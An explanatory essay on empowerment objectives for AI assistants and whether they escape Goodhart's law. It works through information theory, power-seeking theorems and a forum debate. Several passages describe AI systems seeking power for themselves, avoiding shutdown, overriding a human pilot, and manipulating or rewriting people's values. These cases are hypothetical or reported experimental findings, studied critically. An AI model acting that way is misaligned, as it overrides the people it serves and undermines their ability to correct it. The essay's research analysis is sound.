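# Do empowerment objectives that name no goal escape Goodhart's law?

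## What is an empowerment objective, and what does Goodhart's law say?

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent, such as a robot, an animal or a person, can influence what happens next through its actions. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and is measured in bits. An empowerment objective directs an AI system to make this number large. A system can increase its own empowerment, but the proposal relevant to AI safety is that it should increase people's. A household robot, for example, would act so that the person it lives with can bring about a wider range of outcomes, whatever that person wants.

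An empowerment objective is attractive because it is "goal-agnostic", meaning that it neither states nor infers what the person wants. The main worry is Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. The law is relevant because an empowerment objective makes a measure of influence a target.

### Influence in bits

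Suppose Ann sits in a closed room in front of a panel of buttons, and Ben stands outside, where he can see a lamp that the buttons control. Before the lamp changes, Ben is unsure which button Ann will press. Entropy is the name for the amount of his uncertainty. With four buttons, all equally likely, it is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions would settle the matter. Once Ben sees the lamp, some or all of the uncertainty goes away, and the average amount that goes away is the mutual information between Ann's button and the lamp's color:

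$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of the input $X$ (the button), and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the button that remains after someone sees the output $Y$ (the color).

A channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. In Ann's case, it is the panel's wiring. Mutual information depends on both the wiring and how often Ann presses each button. If she always presses the same one, Ben learns nothing from the lamp, however good the wiring is. Channel capacity depends only on the wiring, because it is the maximum mutual information over all the ways she could distribute her presses among the buttons.

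Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated the whole world as the wiring. They wanted a single utility function that would serve any organism, and they noticed that sugar around a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person have something in common: each gives its owner more options. Counting the available actions is a first attempt at measuring options, but it fails, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Channel capacity handles both problems. Their definition takes a sequence of $n$ actions as the input and the agent's situation $n$ steps later as the output:

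$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n})$$

$A_t^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions that starts at time $t$, and the maximum is over every probability distribution $p(a_t^n)$ on such sequences. In the 2005 paper, $S_{t+n}$ is the reading of the agent's own sensor, because the three researchers wanted a quantity that an organism could compute using only the information available to it. However, a mirror gives an agent a great deal of control over what it sees and very little over anything else. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes this objection and the usual remedy, which is to let $S_{t+n}$ stand for the state of the world. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this later definition, with a separate setting for which components of the state count. Empowerment is then the largest amount of information, in bits, that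 an agent's actions can carry into the future state of the world.

Suppose Ann's four buttons reliably turn the lamp red, green, blue and white. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the field's first years, show that when nothing is random, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Four colors give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the fourth button breaks and also turns the lamp blue, Ann can reach only three colors, and her empowerment falls to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. To transmit that much, she would have to make the three colors come up equally often, for example by pressing each blue button half as often as each of the others. If she pressed all four equally, blue would come up half the time and she would transmit only 1.5 bits. By definition, her empowerment is still 1.58 bits however she actually presses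 the buttons.

Noise costs more than one might expect. Take a panel with two buttons, red and green, each of which triggers the other's color one time in ten. A perfect two-button panel is worth 1 bit. With the fault, Ben sees red and can be only 90% sure that Ann pressed red, which leaves him with an uncertainty of

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

so the capacity is about $1 - 0.469 = 0.53$ bits. A fault in one press out of ten has removed nearly half the empowerment. The kind of misfire matters a good deal. If a failed press left the lamp dark, Ben would at least know that it had failed, and the capacity would be 0.9 bits. Cases with more actions and uneven noise have no such tidy formula, and researchers find the maximizing distribution with an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

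When the agent takes several actions in a row, its surroundings start to matter. Salge and colleagues describe the first illustration in this literature, an agent in a grid maze that can step north, east, south or west or stay put. On an open floor, the 25 sequences of two moves end in only 13 cells, which gives $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. In a corner, the same 25 sequences end in 6 cells, or 2.58 bits. An agent that prefers higher scores therefore walks out of the corner toward the open floor, though nobody has told it to go anywhere.

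All of this concerns what the agent could do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, have an example with a cliff. An agent may prefer to stand where jumping off is possible, because that is one more thing it could do, and yet never jump, because it would land somewhere with fewer options. If its footing is unsteady, the same calculation pulls it back a little from the edge. The distribution of actions in the formula is a device for scoring a place, and the agent never has to act it out. (A later variant, effective empowerment, counts the information that a person's actual behavior carries into future states.)

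### From the agent's own options to somebody else's

For about a decade, most of this work concerned agents that raise their own empowerment. The results were often sensible. Simulated controllers kept a pendulum upright and a bicycle stable, with no reward for doing so, because a fallen pendulum or bicycle leaves fewer options. But under the same mathematics, a system can also be scored on another system's empowerment.

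Salge and Polani made that switch for robots that work near people. They wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being, because robots have no usable concept of harm. Their robot computes the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the person's senses, and chooses its own actions to keep that capacity high. In one simulation, a laser beam bars the person's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being hurt. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes that empowerment goes and stands there, but only when the person is close enough to the barrier to walk through. The robot also avoids crowding the person, since being in the way reduces the number of places the person can go. Salge and Polani offered this as a heuristic, not as a complete account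 of ethical behavior.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a training method. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a reward, a number that scores each situation. Their reward adds a term for the person's empowerment to whatever the robot needs for general purposes, such as avoiding collisions:

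$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much the person's empowerment weighs. The first term is still an ordinary hand-written reward. Only the part that concerns helping is goal-agnostic.

The usual way to build a helper starts from the person's goal. A designer can write down a reward that describes the goal, or the system can infer a reward that would explain the person's behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers often frame this inference as an "assistance game", in which the human and the machine pursue a shared reward that only the human knows. Both methods risk reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward the system optimizes and what the person wants. A kitchen robot that earns a point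 for each plate it clears will take plates from people who are still eating. An inferred reward can be wrong because the system has a wrong model of how much, or in what ways, people act irrationally, or because its list of possible goals lacks the real one. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that people may not know their own goals, or may change them, and that even slight errors in a reward function can lead to catastrophic results.

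Du and colleagues illustrate the contrast with four doors. A person is heading for door C. A robot that infers goals watches, wrongly concludes that the person wants B, and opens B. A robot that maximizes empowerment scores each door by the new places it would let the person reach. Door A is too small to walk through and D leads to the same place as C, so opening either adds nothing, just as a second blue button adds nothing to Ann's panel. This robot opens B and C without inferring where the person is going, and the person gets through C.

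*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* extends this reasoning from doors to AI systems far more capable than people. On that view, safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us."

### Goodhart's law

Central banks want to control inflation but cannot set it directly, so in the early 1970s many of them began to steer by the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to count money, depending on which deposits are included, and each country tended to choose the count that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and so with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a post on a central banking blog, appears to be the British economist Charles Goodhart's own account of the episode. The oil shock of 1973–74 and the turmoil around it might have disturbed any economic relationship, but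 Goodhart was struck that in most countries the breakdown was worst for the count that the bank had chosen as its target.

Goodhart turned this into a law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, stating that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and according to the account it rested only on some limited observation, but social scientists took it seriously. The wording most people now know is Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

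Goodhart's account gives two reasons why this happens. The first, which is the core of the Lucas critique in economics, is that the old regularity depended on how people behaved under the old policy. A new policy changes their incentives, so their behavior changes and the regularity breaks down. The second is that authorities who have announced a target have an incentive to show that they hit it, and may change their own conduct to claim success. Both reasons apply only when someone responds to the target.

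In a third route, an AI system that optimizes a number searches for whatever makes the number go up, without any outside party reacting. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this goes wrong. In its general description, which covers them all, people or machines use a metric to improve something and keep using it until further optimization is ineffective or harmful.

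Goodhart's law began as a quip about a pattern, so there is no proof that it holds for every measure and every optimizer. Whether it applies to empowerment depends on the particular measure, what people care about, and what ways a strong search can find to raise the measure without serving what people care about.

### Measured empowerment and real control

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the thing that matters, as when plates cleared stands in for a tidy kitchen. Empowerment has been a proxy from the start. Salge and colleagues describe it as a proxy for "preparedness", which they take as a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. In practice, researchers often use a proxy for empowerment itself. Channel capacity is slow to compute when states are continuous, so for their trials with human users Du and colleagues replaced it with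 the variance of the final states in a sample of simulated futures, which they also called a proxy. Measured empowerment is whichever number the assistant computes.

If the aim is to leave people in charge of their lives, what matters is closer to how reliably they would get the outcomes they pursue, across the goals they might hold. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment, which measures influence, with attainment capability, a measure taken from Heitzig and Potham. For each goal in a set that a person might hold, their attainment capability is the probability that they would reach the goal if they pursued it, with an optional discount for reaching it late. This is the natural way to make real control exact.

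The empowerment formula takes a maximum over every possible way of acting and includes no goal. Attainment instead uses a model of how the person would actually behave when pursuing a given goal, including their mistakes.

If someone peels the labels off the four-color panel, Ann has to guess which button to press, and her chance of getting the color she wants in one press drops from 1 to 0.25. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because the wiring has not changed and Ben could still tell from the lamp which button she pressed. The faulty two-button panel, with its labels on, gives her only 0.53 bits. Yet on that panel she gets red or green nine times in ten when she wants them and never gets blue or white, which averages 0.45 over the four colors. An assistant that chose a panel for Ann by its empowerment would install the unlabeled four-color panel, on which she gets the color she wants less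 often.

The gap is the difference between measured empowerment and real control. It can't be calculated by subtraction, because empowerment is measured in bits and real control is built from probabilities. The gap widens when a change raises measured empowerment while real control stays the same or falls. Klyubin and colleagues described a small, harmless case, a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. They noted that selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is "useful" in the common sense of the word.

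Real control is also imperfect, because it depends on which goals are on the list and how well the model describes the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the quantities they compare would be a safe objective by itself. Real control is the standard for judging measured empowerment because it refers to people getting what they pursue, which a quantity in bits does not.

The last term, optimization pressure, means how hard and how widely a system searches for policies that score high on its objective. The robot with the laser searches very little because it can only choose where to stand, and the best-scoring spot is also a helpful one. A system that could rebuild the room, rewire the panels and change what the person is used to doing would have far more ways to raise the same score, and nobody would have examined most of them beforehand.

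For empowerment objectives, the question is whether real control rises when an assistant maximizes measured empowerment, and up to how much optimization pressure. Real control might keep rising with the score, level off while the score keeps climbing (which Manheim and Garrabrant call the "ineffective" case), or start to fall, which is the harmful case. Evidence that the two rise together under light pressure cannot show which of these will happen. Central banks chose their monetary targets in the 1970s because those targets also had excellent records.

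## Why might an objective without a goal be immune?

Defenders of empowerment objectives often conflate the claim that the assistant has no reward function to misspecify with the claim that a strong optimizer therefore has nothing to exploit.

An objective that names no goal can't misspecify the goal. For example, a robot that only widens Ann's options can't be wrong about which color she likes, because its objective doesn't specify a color.

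The claim about exploitation does not follow. An optimizer exploits a number by raising it without delivering what the number stood for, and this can happen even when the number describes nobody's wishes. The money supply is such a number, and so is the capacity of Ann's unlabeled panel, which is high although she can only guess what the buttons do. If empowerment resists exploitation, it must be for a reason particular to empowerment.

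### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, has offered such a reason. He defended the essay in long exchanges with readers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, and told one of them that empowerment is about as immune to Goodhart's law as an objective can be. His argument goes like this:

1. Give one optimizer a person's goal and another optimizer a proxy for it. Goodharting is the divergence between the courses of events they bring about as both get stronger.
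2. Agents with very different goals seek many of the same means, such as money, knowledge, health and allies. The further ahead they plan, the more alike their plans become.
3. Empowerment measures the thing on which those plans converge.
4. So, of all possible proxies, empowerment stays closest to whatever goal the person turns out to have.

The premise that most goals share the same means is called instrumental convergence. AI safety researchers have mostly treated it as a danger. Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to argue that highly capable AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, whatever their designers intended. Cannell accepts this but uses the same premise to argue that AI could help people. If gaining power is a useful first step toward nearly every goal, then an assistant can help a person whose goal it doesn't know by increasing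 that person's power.

He contrasts this with cruder proxies. Under strong optimization, an AI that maximizes a rough measure of happiness would first gather power for itself, then fill the universe with smiling faces or, more realistically, engineer people to be docile, stupid and blissful. An AI that maximizes human empowerment would also gather power for itself first, but it would then pass that power on to people and keep them alive, since a dead person has no influence.

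In one reply, Cannell put the claim as a formula:

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is the person's true and unknown value function, and $P$ is a measure of their power. The function $f$ represents planning and returns the course of events with the highest total. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.5$ each step halves the reward's value, while at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away keeps about a third of its value. The formula means that for a patient enough planner, maximizing power and maximizing the true value lead to the same plan. Cannell did not derive the formula, but pointed to existing convergence theorems for support.

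If the formula is right, longer and harder planning would bring this proxy closer to the goal, which is the reverse of the usual Goodhart story. Cannell supports this by arguing that people's values drift, so any model of them becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Accounting for that uncertainty leaves a very wide range of goals the person might later hold, and it is plausible that the best way to serve such a range is to keep options open.

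### What Cannell concedes

Exact empowerment would take too much computation in any realistic world, so any assistant that could be built would have to maximize an approximation. Cannell accepts that some approximations may be exploitable. So even if exact empowerment is immune to Goodhart's law, a real assistant might not be.

He also accepts that the exact quantity is flawed. Typing certain fairly short strings of characters right now would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that wealth as yours, although you have no feasible way of finding the strings. He would fix this by counting only actions that the agent could realistically compute.

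Empowerment matches a person's goal exactly only in the limit where the person does not discount the future. Real people do discount it, for example when they sometimes want an expensive dinner tonight. They are also partly altruistic, so they care about more than the influence of their own actions. And it isn't clear how to add up empowerment across many people.

Cannell suggests that an assistant could learn people's short-term wants from their behavior and leave the long term, which he considers the hard part, to empowerment. This is why the title includes "almost". This division seems sensible, but it gives up some of the claim that was true by construction, because an assistant that learns what Ann wants for dinner has an inferred reward and can be wrong about it.

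### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal results on how optimal behavior relates to power. It uses Markov decision processes, models with a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

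A small example shows the result. Ann stands at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a small room whose door locks behind her for good. The right branch leads to a hall, where she can stay as long as she likes or go through one of three doors, to room A, B or C. Those doors also lock behind her for good.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a spread of reward functions $R$, of the best that an agent could do from there:

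$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each place gets a random reward between 0 and 1, the small room's POWER is 1/2, because Ann can only get that one room's reward. The hall's POWER is 4/5, the average value of the highest of four such rewards.

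They then prove that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions, at every discount rate. The proof uses a symmetry: the futures on the right contain a copy of the futures on the left. Staying in the hall forever is just like being stuck in the small room forever, except that it happens in a different place. So whenever some reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the small room and the hall produces one that makes right strictly better. Among all the rearrangements of the same rewards, those that favor left therefore never outnumber those that favor right.

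"Most" therefore means at least half, ignoring ties. If the rewards are random, choosing right is better for four out of five reward functions when Ann is very patient, and for half of them when she cares only about the next step.

Turner and colleagues describe the symmetry behind this result as hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable theorem concerns agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, without discounting. For these agents, only where they finally settle matters, and they tend to head for whichever region has more places to settle. They therefore tend not to end up in any one given state when they could have settled in others. Shutdown is often such a state, and so is "game over" in Pac-Man, which is why most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, including reward functions unrelated to the game's real score. Irregular randomness in the environment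 can break even this looser symmetry.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite models. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, but they expect the main conclusions to generalize. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the result to nearly optimal policies.

### From POWER to empowerment

The definition of POWER supports Cannell's argument considerably. POWER averages over a distribution of goals, so an assistant that raises Ann's POWER improves, by definition, how well she would do on average if her goal were drawn from that distribution and she acted optimally. I know of no sounder version of the claim that there is nothing to exploit.

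The average hides two problems, though. Empowerment and POWER can disagree. Suppose two restaurants each offer two starters and two mains. At one, your starter determines your main, while at the other you choose both freely. Either way, there are two possible states after the first course and two after the second, so empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. A diner who cares about the whole meal is better off choosing freely, and POWER reflects that. Turner and colleagues construct a pair of environments with this structure, and another in which empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd. In the latter, empowerment does not converge as the horizon grows, which is awkward for an argument that relies on very long horizons. They suggest that measuring influence over whole sequences of states might fix this.

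The other problem is that the path to the most power is not always the best path for most goals. In another of their examples, a roundabout route gives access to three final states, while a more direct one leads to only two of them. The roundabout route has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the best choice for only one reward function in three. The other two-thirds give the most reward to a state that the direct route reaches sooner.

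### Is power worth pursuing, or only worth having?

Philosophers have gone further and questioned whether goals converge at all. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, but Gallow lets Sia care about everything, including what she does along the way, so she might prefer to keep calculating digits of π than stop to seize the planet's resources. Given any two acts, random desires are then equally likely to favor either one.

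With more than two options, or several decisions in a row, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve her own desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The last bias is the closest to empowerment. For example, suppose a different prize is offered each day, and taking one ends the game. Sia will very probably wait on the first day, because she would take the first prize only if she preferred it to all the later ones.

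But a bias toward further choices is a weaker conclusion than the health, wealth and long life that Cannell derives from empowerment. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six and otherwise gives her the same choice again. If her desires are random and she commits to a whole plan in advance, she is much more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option, because far more of the available plans begin that way. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't lead to the dangerous conclusion.

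Gallow also distinguishes the value of having power from the rationality of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help most people with their projects, yet few try to become one, because the attempt demands too much and will probably fail. This distinction seriously weakens predictions about what an AI will do. It weakens Cannell's proposal less, because the assistant does the pursuing. If Ann receives the billion as a gift, it only has to be useful to her.

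Gallow's point about definitions hurts the proposal more. If power is the ability to pursue your own ends without cost, it is valuable by definition, but nobody can tell what counts as power for Ann without knowing her ends. If power is the number of available options, an assistant can measure it without knowing her ends, but more is not always better. Options take time to think about, and having more than your neighbors may cause resentment. Empowerment is a definition of the second kind, so it doesn't need to name a goal, but it also doesn't guarantee that more power is better for Ann.

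### Gathering power and spending it

Three of the four rooms lie on Ann's side of the fork, so being in the hall is useful for most goals. Once she is there, the best next step depends on which room she wants. Maximizing empowerment would instead keep her in the hall forever, because she can reach four places in one step from there, which is 2 bits, and she has 0 bits in any of the rooms.

The loss from staying in the hall grows as Ann becomes more patient, that is, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose she wants B, so each step she spends there is worth 1 and every other step is worth nothing. Walking straight there earns her $\gamma^2$ of the largest possible total and staying in the hall earns her nothing, so the loss is 0.25 when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 0.98 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Cannell's formula therefore fails in this example when empowerment is the measure of power. Turner and colleagues'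 theorem covers the turn at the fork but not what happens after it.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, made the general objection that an AI which only maximizes your power has no stake in how you use that power, and has a reason to stop you from using it, since you might use it up. Its easiest course could be to persuade or rewrite you into wanting power for its own sake. Steiner worried that people who started with very different values, such as a sadist and a saint, would then end up the same.

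Gallow's result on desires suggests that an agent with random goals would tend to have reason to preserve them. If so, keeping one's goals is among the things on which goals converge, and the empowerment formula has no term for it. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the convergence claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Cannell replies that an assistant must preserve Ann's identity, or there is no Ann left to empower, and that it has no incentive to change her long-term values, though it might make her more patient. Steiner answers that the assistant would treat preserving her identity as a constraint to satisfy with as little effort as possible.

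Cannell's better defense against the charge of hoarding is that much apparent spending really converts one resource into another. Money spent on an evening with friends, for example, buys social influence. A result from Turner and colleagues helps him here. If two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is one hundredth. A patient assistant would then have almost no reason to interfere with anything Ann can easily undo. This answers some of the readers' examples, such as the tourist on a deep-sea submarine, who is briefly helpless and then comes back up.

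An empowerment objective doesn't handle choices that people can't undo, including many of the ones they care about most. People give away their savings and retire from positions of influence. Some would like permanent limits on their own power; one commenter wanted to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo. Cannell points out that giving up an option can leave a person with more power in the long run, as when someone arranges never to have access to an addictive drug, but that isn't true of giving away savings.

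The best evidence that this problem isn't limited to corridor puzzles comes from the video game Lunar Lander, in which a pilot has to land a spacecraft gently. Du and colleagues trained a copilot on a mix of the game's ordinary reward and an empowerment term. With a moderate weight on empowerment, the copilot steadied the craft and people landed more often. With too high a weight, they reported, the copilot "tends to override the pilot and focus only on hovering in the air". A craft near the ground can reach fewer positions than one in open space, so landing lowers the pilot's empowerment even though landing is the goal. A reader who raised this case with Cannell had nearly started a research project on human empowerment, and gave this problem as one reason for dropping it.

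Cannell replied that the problem came from the settings and the length of the game. If the craft had limited fuel, if running out meant death, and if the pilot had years of a mission ahead after touching down, then landing safely would be the most empowering thing to do. He is right about that version of the game, because landing there leads to more options later, but the objection is about cases where it doesn't. The reader responded that no horizon is safe, because with a short one the assistant hovers and with a long one it never lets you spend your money. The setting that mattered was the weight on empowerment. The copilot helped when the game's own reward, which includes landing, still had enough influence, and it did harm when empowerment dominated. We would expect this pattern from Goodhart's law, though the evidence comes from one simple game with a rough stand-in for empowerment.

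Another reader asked about someone who, after five hundred good years, decides to die. Cannell accepted that an AI maximizing that person's empowerment would oppose the decision, and argued that any well-designed AI would, because most people who want to die would rather be free of their suffering. The reader also objected more generally that if the AI opposes every loss of power, a person who wants slightly less power must negotiate with the AI or overpower it. Cannell answered that an AI that truly empowers people also gives them power over itself. That helps only if the AI's measure of empowerment counts their ability to overrule it, and even then the AI scores higher if they never use that ability to give up power.

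### Does a selfish AI have the same problems?

Cannell's most general reply is that nearly every technical objection to a human-empowering AI also applies to a self-empowering one. Both must model the world, locate an agent in that model, and estimate how much power the agent has. They differ in whose power they try to increase. A bad approximation, he writes, would hamper the selfish system just as much. So anyone who fears a power-seeking AI already assumes that the estimation problem can be solved, and an assistant could use the same solution to empower us.

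This is partly right. An AI that is superb at judging its own power is unlikely to be hopeless at judging anyone else's. But errors about its own power have different consequences from errors about other people's. A self-empowering AI that overrates its control over a panel of buttons will press one, get the wrong result, and have less power than it predicted. It can correct the estimate, and if it doesn't, it will lose to systems with better estimates. The selfish systems left to worry about will be those that judge their own power well.

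An assistant that overestimates Ann's control may lose nothing. It would notice some errors, for example if she fell through a bridge it had rated as safe and could no longer walk. But if she spends years pressing the wrong buttons on an unlabeled panel, her measured empowerment and the assistant's score both stay at 2 bits. The assistant can be excellent at predicting the world and acting in it and still be wrong about what she can do.

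Cannell expects an AI to model other minds by starting from its model of itself and correcting it as evidence comes in. That works best when the other mind is similar. An AI that could work out the panel's wiring at a glance might assume that Ann could use it fully too. Cannell has also argued that the assistant should rely on its own knowledge of the world when it estimates someone's empowerment. His example is a toddler who doesn't see why there is a fence at the top of the stairs. The assistant knows about falling, so it puts up the fence, and the toddler keeps more options in the long run. With the panel, the same policy would make the assistant overestimate Ann's empowerment, because it knows which button is blue and she doesn't. The remedy is to combine the assistant's knowledge of the world with an accurate model of what the person knows. Cannell says that versions suited to human-level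 agents would probably need to account for those agents' actual planning ability.

People can supply some of the missing feedback. Ann can complain about the panel, and a developer whose assistants install useless panels will lose customers. Most products improve this way, and such feedback would probably catch an error as obvious as missing labels. But it works only if Ann notices the problem and the developer gives her complaint more weight than a score that shows nothing wrong.

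## What has been proved about empowerment and people's rewards?

Vivek Myers and four colleagues proved in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that, under certain assumptions, a person's effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward people collect. They called this the first formal link they knew of. Cannell did not prove his formula, and Turner and colleagues' theorems concern POWER, so neither connects a quantity in bits to how well people do.

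### Scoring what people actually do

Empowerment scores a situation by the most informative way of acting in it. Effective empowerment scores it by the way the person really acts:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the assistant, $a^H_t$ is the human's action at step $t$, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, about a hundred on average when $\gamma = 0.99$. The sum includes the discounted information from every step, so the assistant also gains by steering toward situations where the human's later actions will matter.

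On Ann's four-color panel, suppose she likes red and presses it seven times in ten, and presses each of the others one time in ten. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, but a press carries only 1.36 bits to the lamp. An assistant can record what Ann does, whereas it cannot record the best she could do, and this is the main practical reason for the change. (Myers and colleagues estimate the quantity from recorded behavior with neural networks.)

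The argument that the new measure favors the states a person wants to reach over all reachable states is only partly right. On the unlabeled panel, Ann presses all four buttons at random, so each press carries the full 2 bits. Her effective empowerment has gone up, although she can only guess at the colors.

### The theorem

The theorem needs assumptions that rule out cases like this. There are four:

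- The person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward they can expect after taking it. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they nearly always choose the best action.
- Rewards are spread uniformly over all states. Each person in effect divides a fixed budget of reward among the states, and every division is equally likely.
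- Every state is reachable.
- The discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so the horizon is long.

Under these assumptions, for any $\beta > 0$,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\; \mathcal{J}^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H)$$

$\mathcal{J}$ is the total discounted reward that people collect, averaged over all the rewards they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound implies that $\mathcal{J}$ is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, where $e$ is about 2.718 and $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment in nats (about 1.44 bits each). With $\beta = 10$, one nat of effective empowerment guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and four nats guarantee at least twice that.

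The proof, in the paper's appendix, has three steps. First, when every state stays reachable, the direct effect of any one action on the far future fades out, so Ann's action and the far future are connected only through her goal, which shapes both. Second, information cannot grow along this chain from action to goal to future, so her actions carry no more information about the far future than about her goal. Third, a Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal little about their goal when little is at stake. If the options are worth between 0 and 1, the entropy of a choice among $k$ of them is at least $\ln k - (\beta/e)^2$, so the choice is close to random when $\beta$ is small. Informative actions therefore require a fair amount of reward, which gives the floor on reward.

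### What the long horizon does

The assumption about the horizon weakens the result considerably. Suppose Ann can move freely between two rooms, A and B, at every step, and she wants to be in A. Since her total reward cannot exceed 1, each step in A gives her a reward of only $1-\gamma$, and a wrong move loses her one such step. With $\beta = 10$, she heads for A 92% of the time when $\gamma$ is 0.5, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when $\gamma$ is 0.99, because each choice then has little effect on her total reward.

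Her effective empowerment also shrinks, to about 0.005 nats. The bound therefore guarantees her a reward of only about 0.02, while she collects about 0.52, mostly by chance. The same thing happens in any finite world where people can always get back to where they were, as long as $\beta$ stays fixed. Near $\gamma = 1$, the inequality holds because its left-hand side is almost zero. Raising $\beta$ along with $\gamma$ would keep Ann's choices sharp, but the guarantee shrinks in proportion as $\beta$ grows.

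Without reachability, the inequality can be false. Suppose $\beta$ is close to 0, Ann picks one of the two rooms at random, and the door locks behind her for good. Her choice still determines her whole future, so her effective empowerment is nearly 1 bit, but the inequality would require it to be nearly 0. The theorem therefore doesn't cover choices that people can't undo, which were also the hard cases for Cannell.

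### The picture of a region that grows

Myers and colleagues also explain the objective geometrically. If there are three possible states, any forecast of where Ann will be is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that she will be in one of the states. Each action available to her gives one point, and mixtures of those actions fill in a polygon. When the assistant moves a box out of her way, she can spend more time in a state she could barely reach before, so a corner of the polygon moves outward. In this picture, an assistant that maximizes empowerment enlarges the set of futures open to her.

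They connect the picture to the formula by remarking that the mutual information equals the distance from the average forecast to the farthest one, where distance means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The equality holds only when the person acts in the way that maximizes information. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) had already shown in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, mutual information is the average distance, weighted by how often each action occurs. The forecasts for all the actions in use are equally far from the average only when the person maximizes information.

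Ann presses red so often that a red lamp is only 0.51 bits from the average forecast, while each of the other colors is 3.32 bits away. The correct information is the weighted average of these distances, 1.36 bits, whereas the remark would give 3.32 bits.

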